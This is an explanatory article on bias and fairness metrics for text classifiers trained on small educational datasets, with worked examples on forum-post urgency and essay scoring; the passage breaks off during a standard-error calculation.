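# Bias and fairness in text classifiers trained on small educational datasets

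## What are these classifiers, and when is one biased?

A supervised text classifier is a model that learns to assign categories or scores to texts from examples that people have labelled. Schools, universities and testing bodies use such models to sort forum posts, mark short answers, score essays and award credentials. Many of these models learn from a few hundred to a few thousand texts, which is few by machine learning standards, and the students who wrote them often differ from those whose writing the model will later process. As a result, a classifier can work less well for some groups of students than for others. Testing specialists were already arguing about bias in standardised exams in the 1960s, and Baker and Hawn, in their review *Algorithmic Bias in Education*, find much of the present debate in those earlier arguments.

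### How people build one

Massive open online courses (MOOCs) enrol thousands of students, so staff cannot answer every forum post at once. Singhal (2026), in *Cross-Context Urgency Detection in MOOC Forums*, trained a model to rank posts by how soon they need a reply.

The texts were 3,503 English posts from 2,882 students in nine courses that the University of Pennsylvania ran between 2012 and 2015. A coding scheme, which is a written protocol that defines the labels, set out seven levels of urgency, from a post that nobody needs to read to one that the instructor must answer. Human coders practised on spare examples and then labelled posts independently, a step known as annotation. For a further 305 posts from an Indian degree programme, two coders worked separately and settled their disagreements by discussion to give each post a single label. Very urgent posts were rare in the Pennsylvania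 set, and Singhal merged the seven levels into three, but the top category still contained only 50 of the 3,503 posts, or 1.4%.

Training a model means adjusting its numerical parameters to bring its predictions on the training texts as close as possible to the human labels. The model then needs a test on texts it did not train on. Singhal divided the Pennsylvania posts into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this until each part had been the test set once. All the posts from one student went into the same part, because a model can look better than it is when the same writer appears in both training and testing.

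Developers can choose an older design that represents a text by counts of its words, commonly weighted with TF-IDF, which favours words that are frequent in one text and rare in the rest of the collection. A simple model such as logistic regression then learns one coefficient per word, adds up the coefficients for the words in a post and converts the sum into a probability. Developers can train this model on a laptop, and anyone can inspect its coefficients. But it ignores word order. It also ignores words absent from the training texts, which matters when one group's vocabulary hardly appears in them.

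The alternative starts from a pre-trained language model, a neural network already trained on large amounts of general text. Developers then fine-tune the model, which means they continue its training on their own labelled examples. BERT, the best-known example in this literature, was pre-trained on about 3.3 billion words of English Wikipedia and books. In *Which Hammer should I Use?*, Sha, Raković and colleagues (2021) compared the designs on forum posts from Stanford and Monash universities. The neural networks with BERT beat the word-feature models by 1.85% to 5.32%, depending on the measure. The gap was wider in *Analysing Knowledge Construction in Online Learning* (2025), where word-count models scored 0.71 to 0.73 out of 1 and fine-tuned models scored 0.81 to 0.84.

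With very little data, the order can reverse, and a simpler model can do better than BERT. In *Automated Analysis of Learning Outcomes and Exam Questions Based on Bloom's Taxonomy*, Kumar, Gulwani and Singh (2025) classified 600 sentences into six kinds of thinking skill. BERT overfitted badly, matching the training sentences closely but doing poorly on new ones, and they favoured a simpler model trained on artificially enlarged data.

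A large language model (LLM) can also label texts from written instructions, with no training on the task. In Kumar and colleagues' comparison, the best LLMs labelled 72% to 73% of the sentences correctly this way. Sun, Gombert and colleagues (2026) found that LLMs given only instructions generally did worse than models trained on the labelled answers in *ALICE*, a set of German school answers in science and mathematics. LLMs can also cost more to run. In *Enhancing Automated Essay Scoring With Three Techniques* (2026), an LLM given twenty sample essays with each request processed about 10,000 tokens (word fragments) per essay, compared with about 500 for a small fine-tuned model.

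### What a wrong label costs

*Automatic assessment of text-based responses in post-secondary education* (2023), a review of 93 studies, counted 39 systems that only give a grade, 22 that sort responses into categories, 20 that return feedback and 8 that evaluate essays, plus a few that combine text with other material. How much a mistake matters depends heavily on how the system is used.

When a forum classifier misses an urgent post, the student is left waiting, perhaps past a deadline. Sha and colleagues cite several studies that link slow replies to worse performance. A false alarm takes up staff time and delays replies to other students. When a short answer is scored wrongly, the student loses marks or, where the score only guides teaching, gets help with the wrong thing. Errors in essay scores can have far more serious consequences. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification*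 (2026) concerns a French proficiency test with versions for Canada and for French citizenship, where an error of one level may affect where a person can live. When students review each other's work, a model that estimates review quality can hide a good review or give its writer misleading advice. The LivedX platform awards small credentials for skills that students describe in short essays, so a student never receives a credential if the classifier misses its label.

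### Why the datasets are small

Few of these projects have more than ten thousand texts, and many have far fewer. The Monash forum set has 3,703 posts (Sha, Rakovic and colleagues, *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness in Automatic Classifiers of Educational Forum Posts*), and the LivedX set has 2,974 essays (Biswas, Verma and Barber, 2021, *Improving Ethical Outcomes with Machine-in-the-Loop*). Wambsganss, Swamy and colleagues needed five years to gather 9,165 peer reviews, all from one master's programme (2022, *Bias at a Second Glance*).

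Total answer counts also overstate how much data there is, because in scoring each question is nearly a separate task. Sun and colleagues have 16,572 answers spread over 112 questions, or about 148 each. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), which pools earlier results on short-answer scoring, cites evidence that fine-tuned models transfer poorly between question types, so a new question tends to need new labels. Test sets are smaller still. In Seuti and Ray Choudhury's *S-GRADES* (2026), a collection of 14 scoring datasets, they range from 5,835 answers down to 35. The smallest is for computer science, and one of its five questions has only three test answers.

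Expert time is the main constraint. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) worked with two education experts for six months to develop and refine a scheme of 29 labels for what tutors do. In *From Words to Wisdom* (2025), two experts labelled 27 student conversations after a pilot round, and only 6 of them got a second opinion.

Privacy further limits the available data. Sun and colleagues note that much scoring research uses data that nobody outside the project can see. Student records showing who wrote each text are more sensitive than the texts, but researchers need group information to compare a classifier's results across groups. In a chapter for the OECD, Baker, Hawn and Lee recommend that privacy rules should not stop researchers from identifying bias.

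### Counting right and wrong answers

An invented example of 100 forum posts is enough to define the usual measures. Staff have labelled 20 of the posts urgent, and a classifier has flagged 25.

| | Classifier flags the post | Classifier does not flag it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff label: urgent | 15 true positives | 5 false negatives | 20 |
| Staff label: not urgent | 10 false positives | 70 true negatives | 80 |
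| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

The *true positive rate* is the share of urgent posts that the classifier flags, 15 of 20, or 0.75. The *false positive rate* is the share of non-urgent posts that it flags by mistake, 10 of 80, or 0.125. *Precision* is the share of flagged posts that are urgent, 15 of 25, or 0.60. An instructor who opens only flagged posts will notice poor precision but won't see the five urgent posts that the classifier missed, so only the students who wrote them will notice those errors.

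The classifier agrees with staff on 85 posts of 100, which sounds good until one notices that flagging nothing would score 80. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. A process that flagged 25 posts at random would agree with staff on about 5 urgent and 60 non-urgent posts, so chance agreement is 0.65, and

kappa = (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) ≈ 0.57.

Zero means no better than chance and 1 means full agreement. Researchers use the same statistic to compare two human coders.

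Most classifiers give each post a score, and somebody chooses the threshold above which a post is flagged. Suppose a lower threshold would catch 18 of the 20 urgent posts with 24 false alarms, and a higher one would catch 8 with 2 false alarms. Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold gives the *ROC curve*. The area under this curve, the *AUC*, equals the probability that a randomly chosen urgent post scores higher than a randomly chosen non-urgent one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than random guessing. Joining the points for the three thresholds in this example with straight lines gives an AUC of about 0.87. The AUC describes the ranking as a whole, but students are affected only by the threshold in use.

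Essays and short answers usually have ordered scores, and giving a 3 instead of a 4 is a smaller mistake than giving a 0. *Quadratic weighted kappa* (QWK) takes this into account:

QWK = 1 − Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ, with wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / (k − 1)².

Here O is the table of observed pairs of scores, E is the table that chance would produce, and k is the number of score levels. On a scale from 0 to 3, a miss by one point has weight 1/9 and a miss by three points has weight 1. With only two categories, the formula gives ordinary kappa, which is again 0.57 for the forum posts. Human scorers fall well short of 1. The experts behind *ALICE* reached between 0.65 and 0.86, depending on the subject and on what they were scoring.

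### Three things that people call bias

Suppose 50 of the 100 posts come from students whose first language is English and 50 from students with another first language. Staff labelled 12 posts urgent in the English-first group and 8 in the other group. The classifier flags 15 posts in the English-first group, 10 of them correctly, and 10 posts in the other group, 5 of them correctly.

The classifier flags 30% of one group and 20% of the other, which is a disparity in outputs. *Predictive Biases in Natural Language Processing Models* (Shah, Schwartz and Hovy, 2019) defines an outcome disparity as a departure of a model's predictions for a group from an ideal distribution. Somebody has to choose that ideal, because it can't be calculated from the flag rates. If the staff labels are the ideal, the right rates are 24% and 16%, and the classifier has only widened an existing gap from 8 points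 to 10. A university that believes both groups need help equally often would regard the whole 10-point gap as a fault.

The classifier finds 10 of 12 urgent posts from the English-first group (0.83) and 5 of 8 from the other group (0.63), so an urgent post from the second group is less likely to be answered. Baker and Hawn use the word bias only for differences in how well a model performs for each group. The idea comes from standardised testing. Shah and colleagues quote a 1981 definition, under which a predictor is biased if its predictions differ systematically between subgroups that are identical on the thing it predicts. Error rates can differ even when a classifier flags the same number of posts in each group. If this one had flagged 12 in each, it could still have found 10 of the 12 urgent posts in the first group and 3 of the 8 in the second.

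Both calculations assume that the staff labels are correct. But urgency is a construct, a quality that nobody can observe directly, so staff infer it from the wording of a post. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) argue in *Measurement and Fairness* that many of the harms in the fairness literature come from a mismatch between a construct and what is recorded in its place. Suppose that students in the second group ask for help more indirectly, and that staff have therefore labelled four of their urgent posts as routine. A classifier trained on such labels will probably not flag those four posts, and the table will count them as correct decisions. The group's actual true positive rate would then be 5 of 12, or 0.42, but this can't be calculated from the table.

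This is the hardest of the three problems to detect. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) reports that papers often acknowledge possible label bias but rarely measure it. The mismatch need not involve prejudice. Wambsganss and colleagues' labels for peer reviews include the recipient's rating of how helpful the review was, which is a better measure of how the recipient felt about the review than of its quality.

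### Where bias can enter

Bias can first enter through the choice of students. Representation bias occurs when a group is scarce in the training data or within one label, and it can occur even when the dataset is complete. Baker and Hawn describe a model of college graduation whose sample of more than 14,000 students included 44 indigenous students, too few for stable results. They add that some school districts restrict research and some are remote, so their students are more likely to be missing from the data. *Algorithmic Fairness in Education* (2020) cites dropout models that predicted less accurately for women when most of the training data came from men.

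Labellers can favour some categories over others. Of the two experts who labelled the data in *From Words to Wisdom*, one tended to see students getting the task done where the other saw them building knowledge. Such a preference becomes unfair between groups when it is associated with how a group writes.

A pre-trained model has associations from its earlier training. Wambsganss and colleagues measured, for example, whether foreign names were more closely associated with unpleasant words than native names were. The peer reviews they studied showed few such patterns, but the German versions of BERT and two similar models showed substantial ones, which changed with fine-tuning. The test doesn't show whether these associations change the label on any student's text.

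The training objective can also enlarge a gap that the labels already contain. It normally rewards small total error, and where the evidence in a text is weak, the guess with the lowest expected error is whatever was more common in the training data. In Shah and colleagues' example from image captions, women appeared in 58% of the training captions about people in kitchens and in 63% of a model's predictions. For the same reason, a model can have a low average error on Singhal's Pennsylvania posts while missing most of the 50 that needed the instructor.

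Testing on the same students who supplied the training data can hide all of this. About 81% of the Pennsylvania posts needed no action, against 26% of the Indian ones, and rotating the Pennsylvania posts between training and testing would not have exposed the difference. Studies often don't compare groups. *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026), a review of language technology for students' comments on teaching, found plenty of discussion of bias and privacy but very few studies that used a formal fairness metric.

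## Which fairness metrics are used, and what does each one detect?

Most fairness metrics compare a rate or an average between groups. They can lead to different conclusions about the same classifier because each one calculates the rate from different texts. Suppose a university trains a classifier to flag urgent forum posts and tests it on 200 posts from group A and 100 posts from group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
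|---|---|---|
| Posts | 200 | 100 |
| Urgent, according to staff | 100 | 30 |
| Urgent and flagged | 80 | 24 |
| Not urgent but flagged | 20 | 14 |
| Share of posts flagged | 100/200 = 0.50 | 38/100 = 0.38 |
| True positive rate | 80/100 = 0.80 | 24/30 = 0.80 |
| False positive rate | 20/100 = 0.20 | 14/70 = 0.20 |
| Precision | 80/100 = 0.80 | 24/38 = 0.63 |

In the formulas below, G is the writer's group, Y is the staff label (1 for urgent) and Ŷ is the classifier's decision (1 for a flag). P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) is the share of group A's posts that the classifier flags.

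### Demographic parity

Demographic parity, which some authors call statistical parity, requires equal flag rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B).

*Fair Classification via Transformer Neural Networks* (2022) measures the difference between two groups' chances of a favourable prediction. If a flag is favourable because it brings a reply, the difference for group B is 0.38 − 0.50 = −0.12.

The formula for demographic parity does not contain Y, so it does not measure whether the flags are correct. A classifier that flagged half of each group's posts at random would pass. Gardner, Brooks and Baker (2019), in *Evaluating the Fairness of Predictive Student Models Through Slicing Analysis*, also object that a dropout model that satisfied demographic parity could not predict the higher dropout rates of women than men in some data science MOOCs, although the students at risk need that prediction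 to get help.

Testing specialists have a similar reason for distrusting it. Madnani, Loukina and colleagues (2017), in *Building Better Open-Source Tools to Support Fairness in Automated Scoring*, call a test fair when score differences come only from the skills the test is meant to measure. People whose first language uses the Roman alphabet have an advantage on an English test, and they accept this advantage because reading English is one of the skills being tested. They also expect some differences between groups because schooling is unequal.

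But leaving out Y has one advantage. If staff have systematically overlooked urgent posts from group B, every metric that uses their labels will contain the same mistake. The flag rates don't depend on the test labels, so a gap in them can at least prompt somebody to check. (BiasAmp, a related measure, compares the gap in a model's predictions with the gap already in the labels.)

Conditional statistical parity requires equal flag rates only among posts that share some legitimate factor L:

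P(Ŷ = 1 | L = l, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | L = l, G = B), for every value l.

Suppose the posts come from a programming course and a history course, and the classifier flags 60% of programming posts and 20% of history posts, regardless of which group wrote them. Group A wrote 150 of its 200 posts in the programming course, and group B wrote 45 of its 100. The classifier then flags 90 + 10 = 100 posts from group A and 27 + 11 = 38 from group B, as in the table. Demographic parity fails by 12 percentage points, but conditional parity holds.

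The result depends on the choice of L. Course is easy to justify, but post length or spelling would be much harder, because a group may write shorter posts or spell differently for reasons unrelated to urgency, and conditioning on those features could hide a real disparity. Small datasets also limit how many factors L can include, since each one divides the posts further and group B already has only 45 posts in one of the two courses.

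### Equal opportunity and equalised odds

Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B).

For essays, *Operationalizing Automated Essay Scoring* (Plasencia-Calaña, 2025) interprets this as requiring that students who deserve a high score are equally likely to get one, whatever their group. The forum classifier passes, with a true positive rate of 0.80 for both groups. It would still pass if it also flagged all 70 of group B's routine posts, but an instructor would then have to read 94 flagged posts from that group to find 24 urgent ones. False positives also matter when the positive label is a benefit such as a credential, because a classifier could find deserving candidates equally often in two groups and still give many more undeserved credentials to one of them.

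Equalised odds adds the same condition for false positives:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = B).

The example also meets this condition, with a value of 0.20 for both groups. For essays with several score levels, Plasencia-Calaña applies the condition to each level separately. This can expose a model that treats two groups alike in the middle of the scale but unequally at the top.

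Equalised odds describes a classifier at only one threshold. Gardner and colleagues point out that a classifier can rarely satisfy it exactly. Unless the two groups' ROC curves intersect, developers must choose a separate threshold for each group or make some decisions at random. Many people regard separate thresholds as a form of discrimination. Developers who evaluate a model before anyone knows how staff will use it may also have no threshold to test.

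### Why unequal base rates force a conflict

The forum classifier satisfies equalised odds, but it flags 50% of group A's posts and 38% of group B's, and flagged posts from group B are more likely to be non-urgent than those from group A. Both differences come from the groups' base rates rather than careless design. The base rate p, the share of a group's posts that are truly urgent, is 0.5 in group A and 0.3 in group B.

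The flagged posts consist of the urgent posts that the classifier catches and the routine posts that it flags by mistake:

share flagged = TPR · p + FPR · (1 − p).

A classifier labels a share TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p) of a group's texts as positive, where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates and p is the share of the group's texts that are actually positive. With a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2 in both groups, this gives 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.50 for group A and 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.38 for group B. When both groups have the same TPR and FPR, a difference in p always produces different results unless TPR equals FPR, which means that the classifier is guessing.

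Precision works in a similar way. Dividing correct flags by false alarms gives

precision / (1 − precision) = (TPR / FPR) × (p / (1 − p)).

The number of correct flags per false alarm is the ratio of the true positive rate to the false positive rate, multiplied by the ratio of urgent to routine posts. The first ratio is 4 for both groups. The second is 1 for group A and 3/7 for group B. Group A therefore has four correct flags for every false alarm and group B about 1.7, which correspond to precisions of 0.80 and 0.63. The precisions differ only because group B has more routine posts for each urgent one, and so more chances for a false alarm.

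Staff could close one of these gaps only by opening another. A stricter threshold for group B could raise its precision to 0.80, with 16 of 20 flagged posts urgent. The group's true positive rate would then fall to 0.53, and 14 students with urgent posts would wait instead of 6. To equalise the flag rates, staff would have to flag 12 more posts from group B. At least half of these would be false alarms, because only 6 of the 62 unflagged posts are urgent.

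*The many dimensions of algorithmic fairness in educational applications* (Loukina, Madnani and Zechner, 2019) summarises a review of criminal-justice risk scores by Berk and colleagues, who set out five definitions of fairness and showed that no classifier can meet all five except in trivial cases, such as perfect prediction. The forum classifier meets two of them, because its overall accuracy is 0.80 for each group and it is equally accurate for each group given the true label. It fails two others, because its flag rates and precision differ between groups.

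It also fails *treatment equality*, which requires the ratio of false negatives to false positives to be the same across groups. The ratio is 20/20 = 1 for group A and 6/14 = 0.43 for group B. *Evaluation of group fairness measures in student performance prediction problems* (2022) warns that the ratio has no upper bound when a group has no false positives, which can easily happen with a small test set.

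So two researchers can test the same classifier on the same posts and disagree about whether it is fair, without either making a mistake, because they consider different errors important. The base rates of 0.5 and 0.3 come from the staff labels, so part of the difference between them may be label bias.

### Comparing whole ROC curves

Gardner and colleagues wanted a metric that needs no threshold because universities use the same predictions for several interventions, some cheap and some expensive. Comparing each group's AUC needs no threshold, but it can miss differences between groups when their ROC curves cross, because an advantage at one end cancels a disadvantage at the other.

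The difference in AUC between two groups can be zero even when the classifier has different true positive rates for them at the same false positive rate. Suppose group 1's ROC curve runs in straight lines from (0, 0) through (0.1, 0.6) to (1, 1), with the false positive rate given first and the true positive rate second. Group 2's curve runs through (0.4, 0.9) instead. Both have an AUC of 0.75. But at a false positive rate of 0.1, the classifier finds 60% of group 1's urgent posts and only 22.5% of group 2's. At a false positive rate of 0.4, it finds 73% of group 1's and 90% of group 2's.

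The Absolute Between-ROC Area, or ABROCA, measures the area between the curves and counts all of it as positive:

ABROCA = ∫₀¹ |ROC₁(t) − ROC₂(t)| dt.

Here ROC₁(t) is group 1's true positive rate when its false positive rate is t. In the example, ABROCA is about 0.115. Zero means the curves are identical, and the value can't exceed 0.5 if both curves are at least as good as guessing. Gardner and colleagues write that in most cases it lies between 0.5 and 1, but that is the range for AUC, and the ABROCA averages in their own study are all below 0.04.

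ABROCA uses the absolute difference between the two groups' ROC curves, so a value of 0.115 doesn't show which group the classifier serves worse. In this example, each group is served worse in some places. Readers need to see both curves to tell which group is served worse and where.

ABROCA also averages over thresholds that nobody will use. An instructor with an hour to spare can't tolerate a false positive rate of 0.6, but the gap there counts as much as the gap anywhere else on the plot. Gardner and colleagues suggest integrating over the relevant range only. Suppose the instructor can accept a false positive rate of at most 0.1. The average gap between the example's curves over that range is 0.19 in favour of group 1, compared with 0.115.

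ABROCA can't replace a check of the error rates at the chosen threshold. Gardner and colleagues describe it as a comparison across all thresholds. *Evaluating AI Group Fairness* (2024) writes the integral over the false positive rate, so ABROCA compares the groups where their false positive rates match, and they may reach that point at different thresholds. Suppose a classifier gives every post from group B a probability 0.2 lower than it would give the same post from group A. The order of posts within each group stays the same, the curves coincide, and ABROCA is zero. A university that flags everything above 0.5 will still miss many more of group B's urgent posts.

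The same article proposes a relative version of ABROCA and illustrates it with two invented pairs of curves that have similar ABROCA but different relative values. ABROCA also varies from one test sample to the next, a complication that *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (2024) and *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (2025) examine.

### The study that introduced ABROCA

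Gardner and colleagues tried the metric on models that predict whether a MOOC student will persist to the final week of a course. Some of these models use features of forum posts, but none is a pure text classifier. The researchers rebuilt five models from two earlier papers and ran each on 44 courses, training on each course's earlier sessions (about 3.1 million students in total) and testing on its latest session (about 1.1 million in total). They used software to infer gender from students' names and excluded students whose names the software could not classify with confidence.

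| Model | Inputs | Mean ABROCA | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network (LSTM) | 7 activity counts | 0.035 | 0.653 |
| Logistic regression | 7 activity counts | 0.035 | 0.669 |
| Support vector machine | 7 activity counts | 0.031 | 0.693 |
| Decision tree | activity, assignments, forum text | 0.028 | 0.715 |
| Naive Bayes | activity, assignments, forum text | 0.018 | 0.558 |

The two models with richer inputs had lower ABROCA, and the difference between the two sets of inputs was statistically significant. ABROCA also varied strongly between courses. It tended to be higher in courses with a very high share of men or with fewer than about 45% men, and this pattern was similar for all five models.

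In a business course, the neural network's ROC curves for men and women met at four points. An evaluator who picked the threshold for one of those points would have found that the model satisfied equalised odds. At lower thresholds the curves never met, and the model's ABROCA, the area between the two curves, was 0.043, compared with 0.013 for the decision tree.

Naive Bayes has the lowest ABROCA in the table, but its mean AUC of 0.558 is barely better than guessing, so both groups' ROC curves stay near the diagonal and close together. Gardner and colleagues observe that a developer can reduce ABROCA to zero by adding randomness to the predictions, so a low value means little without the AUC. The decision tree's result is more persuasive because it had the best AUC and the second-lowest ABROCA.

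The study also looked for a trade-off between accuracy and fairness and concluded that there is no strict one. Across all pairs of course and model, the correlation between AUC and ABROCA was 0.029, statistically indistinguishable from zero. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the study compared existing models on different courses. It did not change a model to reduce its ABROCA and then measure the effect on its accuracy.

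### The AUC gap, for many groups

ABROCA compares two groups at a time, and a school may want to compare boys and girls within each ethnic group and income level. Lee, Brooks and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Consistent Measure of Model Bias*, recommend the AUC gap to teams that build mathematics tools for low-income middle schools:

AUC gap = max |AUC_g − AUC_h|, over all pairs of groups g and h.

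One fairness metric is the gap between the groups that the classifier serves best and worst. It works for any number of groups, including overlapping ones. If the classifier has several categories, developers can calculate the gap for each category against the rest.

The AUC gap depends only on the groups with the highest and lowest AUCs. It is 0.15 for a model with AUCs of 0.86, 0.85, 0.84 and 0.71 across four groups, and also for one with AUCs of 0.86, 0.72, 0.72 and 0.71, which performs poorly for three groups. The crossing curves above differ, but their AUC gap is zero because each has an AUC of 0.75. Chance alone also tends to enlarge the gap as developers add more and smaller groups, because the gap is the largest difference between any two groups.

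### Metrics for scores

For essays and short answers, testing bodies compare average scores. The *standardised mean difference* (SMD) for a group is

SMD = (mean machine score − mean human score) / SD,

where SD is a standard deviation. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, allow either the standard deviation of the human scores or a pooled one. If human raters give a group 2.60 on average, the machine gives it 2.48 and the standard deviation is 0.80, the SMD is −0.15, and the machine marks the group down.

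The usual warning levels come from a framework that Williamson, Xi and Breyer published in 2012. According to Madnani and colleagues, it was meant for e-rater, the essay-scoring system of the testing company ETS. Casabianca and colleagues use its limit of 0.15 for the difference between machine and human scores. Loukina and colleagues, who examine groups, cite it for a stricter limit of 0.10. Both limits are rules of thumb for deciding when to look more closely.

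The choice of limit matters in practice. In spring 2024 an automated engine scored about seven in ten of the 9.7 million written answers in Texas's state reading and language arts tests without a human score. Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* applies the same 0.15 limit to each student group as to all students. On a random sample that human raters had also scored, every question met the limit for girls, boys, Black, Latino and White students, economically disadvantaged students and emergent bilingual students.

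The average SMDs by group and question type were between −0.05 and 0.03. The agency subtracts the machine mean from the human mean, so a negative value means the machine is more generous. For all students together, one third-grade question had an SMD of −0.13. A group with that value would pass a threshold of 0.15 but fail one of 0.10. The group averages can hide gaps on single questions when positive and negative values cancel out.

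SMD compares average scores, so errors in opposite directions cancel out. If a machine gives half of a group's essays one point too many and the other half one point too few, the SMD is zero. Casabianca and colleagues found a question with an SMD of 0.01 and a QWK of 0.86, both comfortably acceptable, on which the machine still predicted true scores poorly. A response's true score is its average score over many possible human raters. The machine's error in predicting true scores was only 25% lower than the error from giving every response the overall mean.

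Loukina and colleagues separate effects that SMD combines. They measure how much of the variance in the error S − H, the machine score minus the human score, a student's group can explain. Each of their metrics is an R² between 0 and 1, and larger values mean the group has more influence.

- *Overall score accuracy* (OSA) uses the squared error, (S − H)². It detects a group whose scores are less accurate, in whatever direction.
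- *Overall score difference* (OSD) uses the signed error, S − H. It detects a group that the machine scores higher or lower than human raters do.
- *Conditional score difference* (CSD) also uses S − H but accounts for the human score first, and measures how much the group adds. It detects different machine scores for students whom human raters scored alike.

Plasencia-Calaña describes overall score difference (OSD) as an absolute error, but the original definition needs the signed error, because an absolute error can't show which groups gain and which lose.

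Loukina and colleagues tested the metrics on spoken answers to an English test from 4,452 people with six first languages. Human raters had scored the answers from 1 to 4. The metrics work the same way for essays. The researchers built some of the models artificially so that they knew in advance whether those models used information about first language.

| Model | OSA | OSD | CSD |
|---|---|---|---|
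| Random scores | 0.020 | 0.189 | none |
| Human score plus moderate noise | 0.003 | 0.058 | none |
| Native country and test country only | 0.011 | 0.002 | 0.207 |
| Real scoring engine, 77 features | 0.002 | 0.017 | 0.062 |
| Same engine, separate model for each first language | 0.003 | none | 0.135 |
| Same engine, 34 features that vary less with first language | 0.004 | 0.045 | 0.030 |

("None" means no statistically significant effect.)

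The model that used only where people came from had almost no overall score difference (OSD), because it gave everyone in a group roughly the average score that the group deserved. Only the conditional score difference (CSD) detected that strong and weak speakers were getting the same score. The real engine had a milder conflict between the two metrics. Removing 43 features that varied with first language halved its CSD but more than doubled its OSD, and its correlation with human scores fell from 0.71 to 0.67. Training a separate model for each language removed the OSD but doubled the CSD.

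The second row is relevant to anyone with a small dataset. That model had no information about first language, yet German speakers had an SMD of −0.13 and Japanese speakers one of 0.11, both beyond the 0.10 limit. When the input is noisy, a regression model's predictions shift towards the middle of the scale, so strong answers tend to be scored too low and weak answers too high. Human raters had given 41% of the German speakers' answers the top score, and 63% of the Japanese speakers' answers a 1 or a 2. On a subset in which all six groups had the same distribution of human scores, the SMDs fell below 0.02.

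German speakers would be harmed, because their average score would drop from 3.35 to 3.16. But Loukina and colleagues warn that looking for peculiarities in German speakers' answers would waste time, and that the remedy is better accuracy at the ends of the scale.

The SMD can also depend on how researchers calculate it. Loukina and colleagues standardise machine and human scores separately before subtracting. By this method, the engine with a model for each language has an SMD of 0.35 for German speakers, although its OSD shows no significant difference between groups. Machine scores usually vary less than human scores, so standardising them separately enlarges a high-scoring group's lead. Dividing the raw difference in means by one standard deviation, as Casabianca and colleagues describe, would have given a value much nearer zero.

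One weakness of CSD is that it treats the human score as the student's true ability. Two raters who scored the same answers in this study correlated at only 0.66. With raters this inconsistent, a German speaker with a 3 is probably somewhat better than a Japanese speaker with a 3, because the German group is stronger on average and more of its 3s were given to answers that deserved a 4. A machine that measured ability well would then score the German speaker higher, and this would show up in CSD as bias. For the real engine with 77 features, the conditional estimates follow the groups' average human scores almost exactly, from German speakers at the top to Japanese speakers at the bottom. Some of its CSD of 0.062 may therefore come from noise in the human scores. Loukina and colleagues set such problems aside for simplicity and treat the human scores as the gold standard.

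### Which metric fits which decision

The choice depends on who suffers from an error, and on whether anyone has fixed a threshold yet.

| Decision | Main metric | Check as well |
|---|---|---|
| Flag forum posts that need a reply | Equal opportunity at the threshold in use | Precision, because false alarms use up staff time |
| Award or refuse a credential | Equalised odds at the pass mark | Precision, if employers rely on the credential |
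| Choose a model before anyone sets a threshold | ABROCA, with both curves plotted | AUC now, and error rates once a threshold exists |
| Compare many overlapping groups | AUC gap | The AUC of every group |
| Replace human scoring in an existing test | SMD or OSD | OSA and CSD |
| Rank students from different groups on one scale | CSD | How consistently human raters score |
| Share out places on a tutoring scheme when the labels are in doubt | Demographic parity, or its conditional version | The labels themselves |

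For forum posts, equal opportunity matters most because a missed post can leave a student's question unanswered. For credentials, false positives also do harm, because they devalue the credentials that other people earned. When a testing body switches from human to machine scoring, a shift in a group's average score matters even if the machine has no information about the group, because universities will compare this year's scores with last year's.

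Loukina and colleagues similarly distinguish between uses of the same scoring system. If several countries use it separately and nobody compares scores between countries, equal accuracy in each country may be the most desirable property. In a high-stakes international test, they would reject a system that failed on conditional score difference, however accurate it was for each group.

No value of any of these metrics shows on its own whether a model is fair. Madnani and colleagues treat a gap between groups as a reason to review the model, and their open-source toolkit, RSMTool, also compares individual features between students who have the same score but belong to different groups. A gap may come from a feature unrelated to the construct being assessed, such as length, or from something the model leaves out. If human raters reward the quality of an argument and the model measures only grammar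 and vocabulary, a group that argues well in plain language will lose marks, and removing features from the model won't help.

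## Can a small test set show that a classifier is biased?

In the invented example of 300 forum posts, the classifier found 80% of the urgent posts in both groups. But group B had only 30 urgent posts, so each one changes its true positive rate by 3.3 percentage points. If the sample had happened to include three posts the classifier misses in place of three it caught, group B's rate would have been 70%, and somebody might have reported bias. *Sampling error* is the difference between a rate in one sample and the rate over all the texts a classifier will process. It can make a fair classifier look biased or hide a real bias.

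A *confidence interval* shows how large the error could be. A 95% interval comes from a method whose ranges contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples. For a difference between two rates, Newcombe's hybrid score method calculates an interval for each group's rate and combines them. In the forum example, it gives a range from −0.14 to 0.19 for group A's true positive rate minus group B's. The observed gap is zero, but the share of urgent posts the classifier finds could still be 19 percentage points lower for group B.

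### What 741 test posts can show

Sha and colleagues labelled 3,703 Monash forum posts as relevant or irrelevant to the course content and kept a random 20%, about 741 posts, for testing. Students with English as a first language wrote 1,585 of the posts and students with another first language wrote 2,112, so the test set should contain about 317 posts from the first group and 422 from the second. About 63% of the posts were content-relevant, and the classifiers' AUCs ranged from 0.752 to 0.795.

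These figures are enough to estimate how precisely the test set can measure a gap in AUC. The calculation below is original. It assumes that both groups have a true AUC of 0.78 and the same 63/37 mix of labels. The formula comes from Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, who developed it for radiologists. It gives the *standard error*, the typical distance between the AUC in a sample and the true AUC:

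SE = √{[A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (mn)}.

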